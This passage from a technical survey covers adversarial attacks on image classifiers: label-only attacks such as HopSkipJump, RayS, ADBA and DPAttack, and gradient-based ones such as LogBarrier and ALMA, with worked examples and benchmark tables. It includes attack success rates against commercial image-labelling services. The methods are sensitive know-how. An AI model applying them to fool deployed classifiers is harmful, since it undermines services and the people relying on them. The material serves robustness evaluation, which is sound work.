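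In 2017, Brendel and colleagues also tried the attack on two of Clarifai's commercial models, one that recognised more than 500 brands and another that recognised more than 10,000 celebrities. The attack had access only to the top name returned for each image and had to change it to another name or to none. Most of the altered images looked almost the same as the originals, although some had slightly visible noise. Most perturbations were much larger than those for ImageNet networks. The researchers chose the images and gave no success rate, so the test showed that the attack could work but not how often.

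### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, makes use of the labels that the Boundary Attack would waste. Each round has three parts:

1. Bisect toward the original to reach the boundary.
2. Check the labels of many random points very close to the boundary image. Add up the directions that led to misclassified points and subtract those that led to correctly classified ones. The result estimates the direction in which the margin rises fastest.
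3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the new image is misclassified. The next round bisects from there.

The step first takes the image farther from the original, but it helps because the line from the new image back to the original crosses the boundary at a closer point. On the two-pixel classifier, suppose the attack is at (2/3, 0) and checks one nearby point in each of four directions: right, up, left and down. The right and up points are misclassified and the other two are classified correctly, so the estimate points up and to the right at 45 degrees. The true direction, (3, 4), is at 53 degrees. The first step is as long as the current distance and leads to (1.138, 0.471), again ignoring pixel limits. Bisection then ends at (0.43, 0.178), at a distance of 0.465 from the original. One round removes three quarters of the excess over the minimum distance of 0.4.

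With more pixels, the estimate is much rougher. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for its accuracy. If an attack combines the signs from q random, mutually perpendicular directions among d pixel values, the average squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

(2(q − 1)/π + 1) / d.

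HopSkipJump's directions are only nearly perpendicular, but the formula still approximates the gain well. For a CIFAR-10 image, the typical cosine with the true direction rises from 0.018 for a single random move to about 0.14 for an estimate from 100 directions. That is about eight times higher, though the estimate is still far from the true direction.

The nearby points must be very close for their labels to reflect the slope of the boundary and not its curvature. HopSkipJump places them at 1/d of the distance between the original image and the adversarial image before bisection, where d is the number of input dimensions (3,072 for CIFAR-10). Bisection must locate the boundary even more precisely, which takes about 18 queries in ℓ2. Most queries still go to estimating the direction. The number of random directions starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number, so 1,000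 queries are enough for only about five rounds.

Chen and colleagues proved that if a version of this procedure has access to the true gradient and uses suitable step sizes, it approaches a point where the perturbation is parallel to the gradient of the margin. This point is not necessarily the nearest one on the boundary.

"HopSkipJumpAttack: A Query-Efficient Decision-Based Attack" compares HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack on 100 images from ImageNet and 1,000 each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table gives median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks.

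| Classifier | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

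On MNIST, the Boundary Attack had almost caught up with HopSkipJump after 20,000 queries, so HopSkipJump's advantage there was mostly speed. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump was still improving when the test stopped at 25,000 queries. Targeted attacks were much harder. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance was 10.95 when the image had to be classified as a chosen class, compared with 0.84 when any wrong class would do.

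HopSkipJump also has an ℓ∞ version, which steps by the sign of the estimated gradient at each pixel. With 1,000 queries, it found misclassified versions of about 70% of CIFAR-10 images within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach that rate.

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) describes most label-only attacks as repeatedly choosing a path and searching along it for a closer misclassified image. HopSkipJump searches along a straight line, while another attack, CGBA, searches along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary image. On the two-pixel classifier, the semicircle from (0, 0) to (2/3, 0) that bends toward the boundary's direction crosses the boundary again at (0.24, 0.32), the nearest point. If the boundary is flat and the direction estimate is exact, one search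 along the arc would therefore find the nearest boundary point.

### Searching over directions

A second group of label-only attacks searches over directions from the original image instead of over images. For any direction, bisection can find the distance at which the label changes, and the attack tries to find the direction that makes this distance smallest. On the two-pixel classifier, the distance is 0.667 along the first pixel's axis, 0.548 after a 10-degree turn toward the nearest boundary point, and 0.4 in the best direction.

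Running a full bisection for every direction takes many queries. Sign-OPT, an attack from 2019, uses a single query to check whether a slightly changed direction is better than the current one. It moves along the new direction by the current boundary distance and checks the label. If the image there is misclassified, the boundary is normally closer in the new direction. The Boundary Attack's sideways move uses the same check, but Sign-OPT combines the results from about 200 random changes into one estimate of how to improve the direction. It bisects only when it updates the direction and has to measure the new distance.

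RayS, from 2020, works only for ℓ∞ and considers only directions that change every pixel by the same amount, either up or down. Successful ℓ∞ perturbations often have this form, and a linear classifier always has a smallest perturbation of this form if pixel limits do not interfere. RayS begins by raising every pixel. It then reverses the sign for half of the pixels and keeps the change if the boundary is closer in the new direction. It does the same with the other half, then with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. The large blocks allow quick early progress because neighbouring pixels often have gradients with the same sign.

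On the two-pixel classifier, raising both pixels is already the best choice and reaches the boundary at a distance of 2/7. Lowering the first pixel and raising the second increases that distance to 2, which is beyond the pixel range. Raising the first and lowering the second only reduces the margin, so it never reaches the boundary at any distance. A sign direction may therefore never reach a misclassified image, which is a serious problem for targeted attacks.

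Each bisection in RayS takes about ten queries. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) reduces this number by comparing two new directions at the same trial distance, without measuring the exact distance to the decision boundary along either. If only one of the two images is misclassified, the attack keeps that image's direction. If both are misclassified, it tries a smaller distance, and if neither is, it tries a larger one.

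The best trial distance is the median of the likely boundary distances. If each of the two directions independently has a probability p of being misclassified at the trial distance, the chance that exactly one is misclassified is 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2. The attack then needs an average of two trials of two queries each, or four queries per comparison. In practice, it used between 3.4 and 3.9.

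Wang and colleagues tested both attacks on six ImageNet networks with a threshold of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. RayS succeeded on 98.8% to 100% of images and the median version of ADBA on 99.3% to 100%. ADBA needed fewer queries, averaging between 198 and 686, while RayS averaged between 470 and 1,244. When limited to 1,000 queries, ADBA succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%.

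### Momentum and smaller search spaces

Xu and colleagues added momentum to Sign-OPT to create an attack called ARS-OPT. The attack uses its recent moves to choose a point ahead of the current direction, and estimates the gradient there. They proved that an idealised version converges faster than Sign-OPT if the boundary distance is a smooth, convex function of the direction, which may not hold for a network's boundary.

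They tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a network called Inception-v4. The table shows mean ℓ2 distances.

| Attack | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| CGBA-H, smaller search space | 4.10 | 11.56 |
| QEBA, smaller search space | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller search space | 3.92 | 7.38 |
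| ARS-OPT with two substitute networks | 3.05 | 12.32 |

CGBA-H is a variant of CGBA, and QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump. Momentum helped targeted attacks but slightly hurt untargeted ones. Reducing the search space had a larger effect than momentum on both. The smaller version of ARS-OPT draws its random directions from a space with 9,408 dimensions instead of 268,203. In the formula above, a smaller d gives a better estimate from the same number of queries, but the estimate can capture only the part of the gradient that lies in the smaller space.

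The attack in the last row of the table needs more than the target's labels, because it also uses the gradients of two other networks. This extra information made a large difference on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. With 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7% and ARS-OPT with two substitute networks on 78.8%. The threshold for success was loose, at an ℓ2 distance of about 12.3 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

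### Success with fewer than 100 queries

DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, improves on RayS and ADBA by starting in a better direction. It divides the original image into small blocks and measures how much each spatial frequency varies from block to block. It then generates noise with the same variation and uses the sign of the noise at each pixel as the starting direction. This requires no queries. On a ResNet-50, the boundary lay at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078 in these directions, compared with 0.315 for uniform noise and 0.362 for real images of another class.

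The noise contains runs of neighbouring pixels with the same sign. DPAttack flips the sign of whole runs together, while RayS and ADBA divide the pixels into equal blocks that may cut across runs. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 pixel values, but the noise has only about 6,000 to 20,000 runs, depending on the size of the blocks used to generate it.

Liu and colleagues measured these success rates on 200 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.05:

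| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 99.0% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

DPAttack's advantage is largest with very few queries and almost disappears by 3,000. A tester who can make thousands of queries per image would therefore gain little from it on an undefended network like this one.

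The HopSkipJump row is hard to reconcile with the attack's original results. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues reported a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of their adversarial images were well within 0.05 of the originals. Liu and colleagues found a success rate of 21% with the same number of queries, and Wang and colleagues found 12.7% with 10,000. The cause is unclear, but the newer runs may have stalled. In Liu and colleagues' test, the success rate barely changed after 500 queries, while in the original test the median distance fell from 0.057 to 0.017 between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. The newer results are therefore weak evidence of how well HopSkipJump can perform.

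DPAttack's better starting direction did not always help on its own. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, with 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded on 45.0% of images when it started by raising every pixel, but on only 37.0% when it used DPAttack's start. DPAttack's start and search together succeeded on 50.5%.

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services with the same threshold of 0.05. DPAttack succeeded on every test image with Google's and Imagga's services, on 90% with Baidu's and on 75% with Tencent's. ADBA's success rates ranged from 33% to 83%. The median number of queries in a successful DPAttack run was between 21 and 23.

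### Reaching a chosen class

Sign directions work less well for targeted attacks. A photograph of the target class can guide a RayS-style search, but the search can use only the sign of the photograph's difference from the original at each pixel. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, found that such a direction reached the target class at some distance in 38.7% of cases on CIFAR-10, 11.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.1% on ImageNet. Directions based on images from other classes reached it less often, in only 0.5% of cases on ImageNet.

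The GuidedRay attack makes many altered copies of the target-class image by adding noise, rotating, cropping or changing colours. It uses one query to test the direction given by each copy. When a direction reaches the target class, the attack refines it with RayS's search. Varied copies work better than similar ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of 200 similar copies contained at least one working direction in 73% of trials, compared with 98% for a set of very different copies.

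Yuan and colleagues found these targeted success rates for attacks with 5,000 queries and one image of the target class. RayS did not use the image. Bounce is another recent label-only attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | CIFAR-100, ε = 0.03 | ImageNet, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |

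The ImageNet threshold allows each pixel to change by a fifth of its full range, so these perturbations can be easy to see. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose from 40.2% to 77.4% when it had access to 30 images of the target class.

All of these attacks succeed much less often on adversarially trained classifiers. On one such CIFAR-10 network, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images with 5,000 queries, and no attack it was compared with exceeded 1.3%. For untargeted attacks with 1,000 queries, Liu and colleagues' highest success rates on adversarially trained networks were 22.5% on CIFAR-10 and 50.5% on ImageNet.

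## Keeping every image misclassified with a barrier term

HopSkipJump needs a hundred or more queries for a rough estimate of the direction in which the margin rises fastest. A tester with access to the classifier's gradients can compute the exact direction with one forward and one backward pass. The LogBarrier attack uses these gradients but, like the label-only attacks, starts from a misclassified image and moves it toward the original.

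### The objective and its two forces

A minimum-distance attack must keep the margin m(x′) positive. That condition gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because an image either meets it or doesn't. Finlay and colleagues replace it with a term that rises as the margin shrinks. For the ℓ2 norm, their attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² − λ log m(x′),

where λ is a positive weight. As the margin falls to zero, its logarithm falls to minus infinity, so the barrier term grows without limit. The gradient of the objective is

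2(x′ − x) − (λ / m(x′)) ∇m(x′).

Gradient descent moves the image against this gradient, so each step combines a pull toward the original image with a push in the direction that raises the margin m. The pull weakens as the image gets closer to the original. The push has strength λ/m, so if λ is 0.1, its strength is 0.1 at a margin of 1 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. Far from the boundary, the attack therefore mostly reduces the distance to the original image.

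The push also changes the direction in which the image moves. On the two-pixel classifier, the image (1, 0) has a margin of 1, a pull of (−2, 0) and a push of 0.1 × (3, 4), or (0.3, 0.4). The pull and push add up to (−1.7, 0.4), so the image moves inward and sideways, toward the nearest boundary point. The pull alone would take it to (2/3, 0), where bisection ended.

Because the barrier uses a logarithm, its gradient doesn't depend on the scale of the classifier's outputs. Multiplying all outputs by 10 multiplies both the margin and the margin's gradient by 10, and these factors cancel in the barrier's gradient. The same change would make the Carlini–Wagner penalty ten times as strong.

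### Why λ shrinks in rounds

For a fixed λ, the image settles where the pull and the push cancel out. On the two-pixel classifier, that point lies in the direction (3, 4), where an image at distance d has a margin of 5d − 2. The forces balance when 2d = 5λ/(5d − 2), which gives

d = (0.4 + √(0.16 + 2λ)) / 2.

At λ = 0.1 the distance is 0.5, a quarter more than the minimum of 0.4. A smaller λ lets the image settle closer to the boundary. The attack multiplies λ by 0.75 after each round and begins the next round from the image it has reached:

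| Round | λ | Distance at balance | Margin | Strength of the push (λ/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.478 | 0.392 | 0.191 |
| 5 | 0.0316 | 0.436 | 0.181 | 0.175 |
| 10 | 0.0075 | 0.409 | 0.046 | 0.164 |
| 15 | 0.0018 | 0.402 | 0.011 | 0.161 |

The balance points for all values of λ form the central path. Here the path is a straight line that ends at (0.24, 0.32), but for a network it can bend. The last column approaches 0.16, which is also the smallest penalty weight c that lets the Carlini–Wagner attack reach the boundary on this classifier. The barrier method finds this weight without a search because the strength of the push depends on the margin.

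Starting with a tiny λ would make the barrier function hard to minimise, because its gradient would change very rapidly near the boundary, as *Constrained Deep Networks* (Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues, 2019) explains. Gradient descent settles at a balance point only if the step size times the curvature of the objective is below 2. For the two-pixel classifier, with LogBarrier's ℓ2 step size of 0.005, that product is 0.06 in round 1 and 1.83 in round 15. A sixteenth round would raise it to 2.4, and the image would jump back and forth around the balance point.

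### The algorithm and its published settings

For the ℓ2 norm, the attack works like this:

1. Add random noise to the original image until the classifier gets it wrong. The noise comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0005 at first. Each further draw is 1% larger and adds to the noise already there. The attack makes up to 1,000 draws and clips the pixel values after each.
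2. Set λ to 0.1.
3. Take a gradient descent step of size 0.005 on the objective, then clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
4. If the classifier now gets the image right, move it halfway back toward the previous image. Repeat until it is misclassified again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 200 times. End the round early if the image moves by 0.000001 or less.
6. Multiply λ by 0.75 and return to step 3, for 15 rounds in all.

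The ℓ∞ version uses a step size of 0.1 and up to 25 rounds of 1,000 steps. The limits allow about 3,000 gradient computations per image for ℓ2 and 25,000 for ℓ∞. Backtracking and starting from noise add forward passes.

Suppose the attack on the two-pixel classifier starts at (1, 0) instead of a noisy image. After round 1, the attack's image is 0.511 from the original, slightly farther than the balance point at 0.5, because it is still a little to one side of that point. By round 15, the distance has fallen to 0.402.

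With real images, the attack may follow the central path only loosely. At a step size of 0.005, the pull reduces the distance by 1% per step. An image that starts at a distance of 5 and should end near 0.1 needs about 390 steps, almost two full rounds, and λ has begun to shrink by then.

Finlay and colleagues used noise to create starting images because it gave closer ones than natural images of another class did. They suggest running the attack from several random starts but didn't do this themselves. For ImageNet, they required the right class to fall outside the classifier's top five. That version starts from an image that already meets this requirement and adds up five barrier terms, one for the gap between each of the five largest outputs and the output for the right class.

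In the published pseudo-code, if none of 1,000 noise draws changes the label, the main loop receives a correctly classified image. The barrier term is undefined for that image, and backtracking may never end. The pseudo-code also returns the latest image instead of the one closest to the original, and one strong push near the boundary can move the latest image farther away just before the attack stops.

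### A stand-in for the ℓ∞ norm

The ℓ∞ norm suits gradient descent badly because its gradient involves only the pixel with the largest change. On a colour photograph, the pull would adjust one of thousands of values at a time. Finlay and colleagues minimise a smooth approximation instead:

Σ |δᵢ| exp(α|δᵢ|) / Σ exp(α|δᵢ|),

where δᵢ is the change to pixel value i. This is an average of the changes that gives larger ones exponentially more weight. For changes of 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 0.2 with α = 0, 0.276 with α = 10 and almost exactly 0.3 with α = 100.

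With more pixels, α has to be much larger. Suppose a perturbation changes one value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 and the other 3,071 by 0.01. With α = 100, the approximation gives 0.01005, about a third of the true norm, because the many small changes outweigh the large one. With α = 1,000, it gives 0.03. The published list of default settings doesn't include α, so anyone rebuilding the attack has to choose it. They should also measure the final perturbation with the true norm, since any error in the approximation is an underestimate.

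In *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics*, Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues (2019) dropped the approximation. They write in another version of the paper that it needed "far too many iterations to make progress". Their attack, ProxLogBarrier, applies gradient descent to the barrier term alone, then reduces the distance in a separate proximal step. For ℓ∞, this step trims the largest pixel changes down to a common level until it has removed a total of μ. With μ = 0.1, it turns changes of 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.2 and 0.1. ProxLogBarrier keeps the backtracking and also saves the closest image.

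For ℓ2, the proximal step shortens the perturbation by μ. With the published value, μ = 1, the paper's formula reduces any perturbation shorter than 1 to zero. This would return the image to the original and cancel the barrier's push, so backtracking alone would determine the next image. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, ProxLogBarrier's median distance was 0.115, far below 1. Either the experiments scaled this step differently from the formula, or backtracking largely determined the results.

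### What the barrier does and what backtracking does

Gradient descent moves an image in jumps, so it can cross an infinitely high barrier that would stop an image moving continuously. Suppose λ is 0.0001 and the image on the two-pixel classifier is at distance 0.4035 in the direction (3, 4), with a margin of 0.0175. In a step of size 0.005, the distance term pulls the image inward by 0.0040 and the barrier term pushes it outward by only 0.0001. The image lands at 0.3996, where the classifier labels it correctly. The margin is now negative, so the barrier term is undefined. An implementation that used the gradient formula anyway would push the image farther into the correctly classified region.

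Backtracking repairs the step by moving to 0.4016, halfway between 0.3996 and 0.4035, where the image is misclassified. Repeated halving always succeeds because the candidates approach the previous image, which has a positive margin, as does every image close enough to it. The candidates also stay within the pixel range because both ends of the line do. If the starting image is misclassified, so is every image the attack keeps.

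A push can also be too strong. At distance 0.4001 and λ = 0.0018, the margin is only 0.0005, and the next step moves the image out to 0.485. On the two-pixel classifier this only slows the attack, because every image farther out in that direction is misclassified. A network, however, may classify the image correctly where it lands. Finlay and colleagues include backtracking for this reason, and describe it as a safety measure for something they rarely saw.

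Their ℓ2 settings suggest that backtracking may do more than that. On a flat boundary 1.3 from the original image, close to the attack's average distance on MNIST, the steps stop settling from round 8 onward. The image then repeatedly crosses the boundary and backtracks, so backtracking becomes a regular part of the search. This reduces accuracy only slightly, since the image usually stays within 1% of the minimum distance.

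Without the barrier, backtracking would still keep every image misclassified, but it wouldn't find one as close to the original. With λ = 0, the image starting at (1, 0) moves straight toward the original and stops at (2/3, 0), 0.667 away. With the barrier's gradient, it ends 0.402 away.

Neither the March 2019 preprint by Finlay and colleagues, nor their conference poster, nor the ProxLogBarrier paper reports a test without the barrier. The published success rates therefore apply to the combination of a noise start, many small steps, a barrier and backtracking, and can't show that the logarithm matters. Setting λ to zero would be too easy a test, because the attack would lose all information about the boundary's direction. A more informative test would replace the logarithmic push with one of constant strength along the margin's gradient and leave everything else unchanged.

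### What the theory assumes

A barrier method on a convex problem with one constraint finds a balance point where the objective exceeds the true minimum by at most λ, a standard result that Kervadec and colleagues restate. On the two-pixel classifier with λ = 0.1, the squared distance is 0.25 at the balance point and 0.16 at the true minimum, so the excess is 0.09.

The proof also gives a lower bound on the distance. In round 1, the push has a strength of 0.2 at the balance point. The function ‖x′ − x‖² − 0.2 m(x′) has a minimum of 0.15 over all images, misclassified or not, and reaches it at the balance point. A misclassified image has a positive margin, so its squared distance is larger than the function's value and therefore larger than 0.15. No misclassified image can be closer than √0.15, or about 0.387. By round 15, the same argument places the minimum distance between 0.39999 and 0.4022,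 while an ordinary attack can provide only the upper bound.

For a network, the inequality still holds, but it no longer provides a usable lower bound, because that requires the lowest value of that function over all possible images. Gradient descent finds a point where the function's gradient is zero, and a lower value may exist elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues point out that the barrier problem's solution approaches the true one as λ goes to zero, but this too applies to the best solution for each λ, which the attack may never find.

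Other assumptions fail as well:

- **Convexity.** The set of misclassified images can be curved and can consist of separate pieces, so LogBarrier can settle in a local minimum just as the label-only attacks can.
- **Smoothness.** Classical barrier methods use Newton's method, which needs second derivatives. Many networks use ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. The margin also has a kink wherever two wrong classes tie for the largest output.
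- **Accurate solutions.** The guarantee applies to the balance point of each round, but LogBarrier stops a round after a set number of steps whether or not the image has reached it.

A fixed step size causes trouble even on a linear classifier, because the barrier's gradient grows without limit near the boundary. *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (2019) describes a remedy by Hinder and Ye, who adapt each step to the current margin m. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, a step no longer than m/(2L) uses up at most half of it. On the two-pixel classifier L is 5, so an image at 0.4035 may move by at most 0.00175, which keeps it misclassified without backtracking. Hinder and Ye proved that, for smooth functions, this rule converges to an approximate balance point even without convexity. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application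 to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses adaptive steps, because the usual analysis of gradient descent with preset steps doesn't carry over to a barrier. A tester attacking a deep network rarely knows L, and an overestimate makes every step shorter than necessary.

Pooladian and colleagues motivate ProxLogBarrier with a convergence theorem that allows a nonconvex barrier term. The theorem requires the set on which that term is defined to be convex and the term's gradient to change at a limited rate. It also requires the barrier to be defined at every image to which the distance term assigns a finite value. The original image always violates this last condition, because its distance is zero but its margin is negative, which leaves the barrier undefined there. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the attack, even on the two-pixel classifier.

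### Rejection, penalties and multipliers

The Boundary Attack keeps images misclassified by rejecting any move that would make the classifier correct. This requires no gradients, but it uses little of the information a failed move could provide. LogBarrier's backtracking is a milder form of rejection that shortens a bad move instead of discarding it.

A penalty, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack, pushes the image back only after it crosses the boundary, and the tester has to find the penalty's weight.

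Multiplier methods adjust that weight during the search. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, built an attack called ALMA on this principle. It starts at the original image and adds to the distance a function P of y, a scaled version of the margin with its sign reversed, so that y is positive when the classifier is right:

- for y ≥ 0, P = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6;
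- for y < 0, P = μy/(1 − ρy).

The slope of P is the strength of the push. It equals the multiplier μ at the boundary and is larger on the correctly classified side and smaller on the misclassified side. After each step, ALMA moves μ toward the current slope, so μ grows while the image is correctly classified and shrinks while it is misclassified. μ can stay constant only when y is zero and the image is exactly on the boundary. On the two-pixel classifier, with the plain margin in place of the scaled one, this happens at (0.24, 0.32) with μ = 0.16. The barrier method reaches the same point only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

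The textbook version of this method solves a full minimisation problem before each update of μ, which proved too slow for attacks. ALMA updates the image and μ together, but μ then tends to change abruptly. Averaging μ over recent steps reduced the final ℓ2 distance on one MNIST image from 2.13 to 1.71. If ALMA has found no misclassified image and y has fallen by less than 5% in ten steps, it multiplies ρ by 1.2 to push the image harder toward misclassification. Once it has found one, the step size begins to decay toward a hundredth of its initial value. ALMA returns the closest misclassified image from the whole run.

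The table shows ℓ2 results without a distance threshold, averaged over four MNIST classifiers and three each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. All three groups include adversarially trained classifiers.

| Attack | Forward passes per image | MNIST success | MNIST median distance | CIFAR-10 median distance | ImageNet median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 7,200–8,600 | 40.2% | undefined | 0.40 | 0.57 |
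| APGD with a threshold search | 5,300–12,300 | 99.98% | 2.52 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.61 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| FMN | 1,000 | 96.0% | 1.77 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| ALMA | 1,000 | 100% | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| ALMA | 100 | 99.7% | 2.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

ALMA with 1,000 passes matched or nearly matched the best distance on every dataset. With only 100 passes, it did worse on MNIST than DDN, whose median distance was 1.86. ALMA can also minimise other measures of distance, including two that track human perception of colour and image similarity, because it needs only their gradients.

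These results suggest that an attack doesn't have to keep every image misclassified. ALMA crosses the boundary freely, which doesn't hurt its results because it saves the best image it finds. However, the tests didn't include LogBarrier, so they don't show which of the two finds smaller perturbations.

As a compromise, Kervadec and colleagues define a barrier on both sides of the boundary. For a margin m, it is the usual −λ log m when m is at least λ². Below that, it continues smoothly as a straight line with slope −1/λ. An attack with this barrier could start anywhere, including at the original image. For a correctly classified image, the size of the slope would grow as λ shrank, from 10 in LogBarrier's first round to 561 in the fifteenth. On the two-pixel classifier, one step of size 0.005 would then move the image by 14, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so the step size would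 have to shrink along with λ.

Kervadec and colleagues used this barrier to train networks that outline objects in images. It did best where many constraints competed. In one test on prostate scans, its outlines scored 0.813 on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct region, while the penalty and two multiplier methods scored zero. Kervadec and colleagues mention adversarial robustness only as a possible application. An attack has only one difficult constraint, so it may benefit less from the barrier.

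The methods differ mainly in how strongly they push along the gradient on either side of the boundary:

| Method | Example | Push on a misclassified image | Push on a correctly classified image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Boundary Attack | none | not allowed there |
| Penalty | Carlini–Wagner | none | constant, c |
| Barrier | LogBarrier | λ/m, without limit | not allowed there |
| Multiplier | ALMA | below μ, weaker farther in | above μ, stronger farther out |
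| Two-sided barrier | image segmentation | λ/m, up to 1/λ | constant, 1/λ |

### General-purpose solvers

A tester could also use existing optimisation software on the minimum-distance problem. Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*, using IPOPT, a solver that combines barriers with Newton steps. They looked for the smallest total change to an MNIST digit that made a network assign at least 60% probability to a chosen wrong class. Their networks had between 167,000 and 274 million parameters.

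Solving time depended heavily on how they presented the network to the solver. When they gave every neuron its own variables and constraints, a network with 5 million parameters took 3.2 hours, and one with 18 million exceeded the five-hour limit. When they gave the solver only the network's outputs and derivatives, computed on a graphics processor, every network took between 2 and 12 seconds and at most 149 iterations.

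The solutions were still only local. For the network with 5 million parameters, the two formulations ended at total changes of 6.1 and 5.9, so at least one did not reach the global minimum. The method is also hard to apply to larger images, because Newton steps need the second derivative for every pair of pixels. That is about 307,000 numbers for an MNIST digit, 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image and about 11 billion for a typical ImageNet image.

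IPOPT also requires smooth functions, so Parker and colleagues chose networks with smooth activations. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond $\ell_p$ Metrics* (2022) proposes a different solver, PyGRANSO, which can handle kinks in both the network and the distance measure. The pixel range alone imposes two constraints per pixel value, which slows such a solver down. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) combines each group of constraints into one by taking the ℓ2 norm of the violations. Combining them introduces new kinks, which PyGRANSO can also handle, and the solver needed much less time and fewer iterations than with separate constraints.

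## Following the boundary with gradients

A general-purpose solver has to deal with the network's whole curved boundary. The Brendel–Bethge attack makes the problem much easier by replacing the boundary near the current image with a flat surface. It finds the best step along that surface, then repeats from the new image. Like LogBarrier, it starts from a misclassified image and uses the margin's gradient, but it replaces the barrier term with an equality constraint that keeps the image close to the boundary while allowing it to cross.

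### The problem at each step

Let x be the original image and z the current one. After a small step δ, the margin is approximately m(z) + ∇m(z) · δ. The images for which this expression is zero form a plane, which is the attack's local estimate of the decision boundary. The attack then looks for the step that will

minimise ‖z + δ − x‖, subject to

- **∇m(z) · δ = −m(z).** The step must end on the plane. If z is already on the boundary, the right-hand side is zero and the step runs along the plane. Otherwise the step also has to close the gap.
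- **0 ≤ zᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i.** The new image must be a valid image.
- **‖δ‖₂ ≤ r.** The step must stay within a trust region, a ball of radius r around z in which the attack relies on the plane. This limit applies to the ℓ2 length of the step even when the attack minimises another norm.

The plane constraint has the wrong sign in the paper by Brendel and colleagues, so an attack rebuilt from the paper would take steps that double the margin instead of removing it. Brendel's code in *BrendelBethge attacks* (wielandbrendel, 2019) has the correct sign. It also handles the case where the plane is too far away to reach, by ignoring the distance to the original and taking the largest step toward the plane that the other two constraints allow.

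The attack first moves its starting image toward the original with up to ten steps of bisection. Brendel and colleagues started from the nearest test image with a different predicted label. The reference implementation, in the Foolbox library, starts from noise unless the tester supplies another starting image. *brendel bethge attack* warns that the noise search sometimes fails and recommends using other clean images from the dataset instead.

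On the two-pixel classifier, bisection from (1, 0) ends at (2/3, 0). Because the classifier is linear, the plane at that point is the true boundary. With a large trust region, the best step is (−0.427, 0.32), which has length 0.533 and leads straight to the nearest boundary point, (0.24, 0.32).

With r = 0.1, the attack follows the same line in six steps:

| Step | Length | Distance from the original |
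|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.590 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.463 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.422 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.401 |
| 6 | 0.033 | 0.400 |

The early steps reduce the distance most, because the line at first runs more directly toward the original.

### Solving for the step quickly

For a CIFAR-10 image, this problem has 3,072 unknowns, and the attack may have to solve it 1,000 times. Brendel and colleagues found general solvers such as ECOS and SCS too slow and numerically unstable at this size, so they wrote their own solvers based on the problem's dual.

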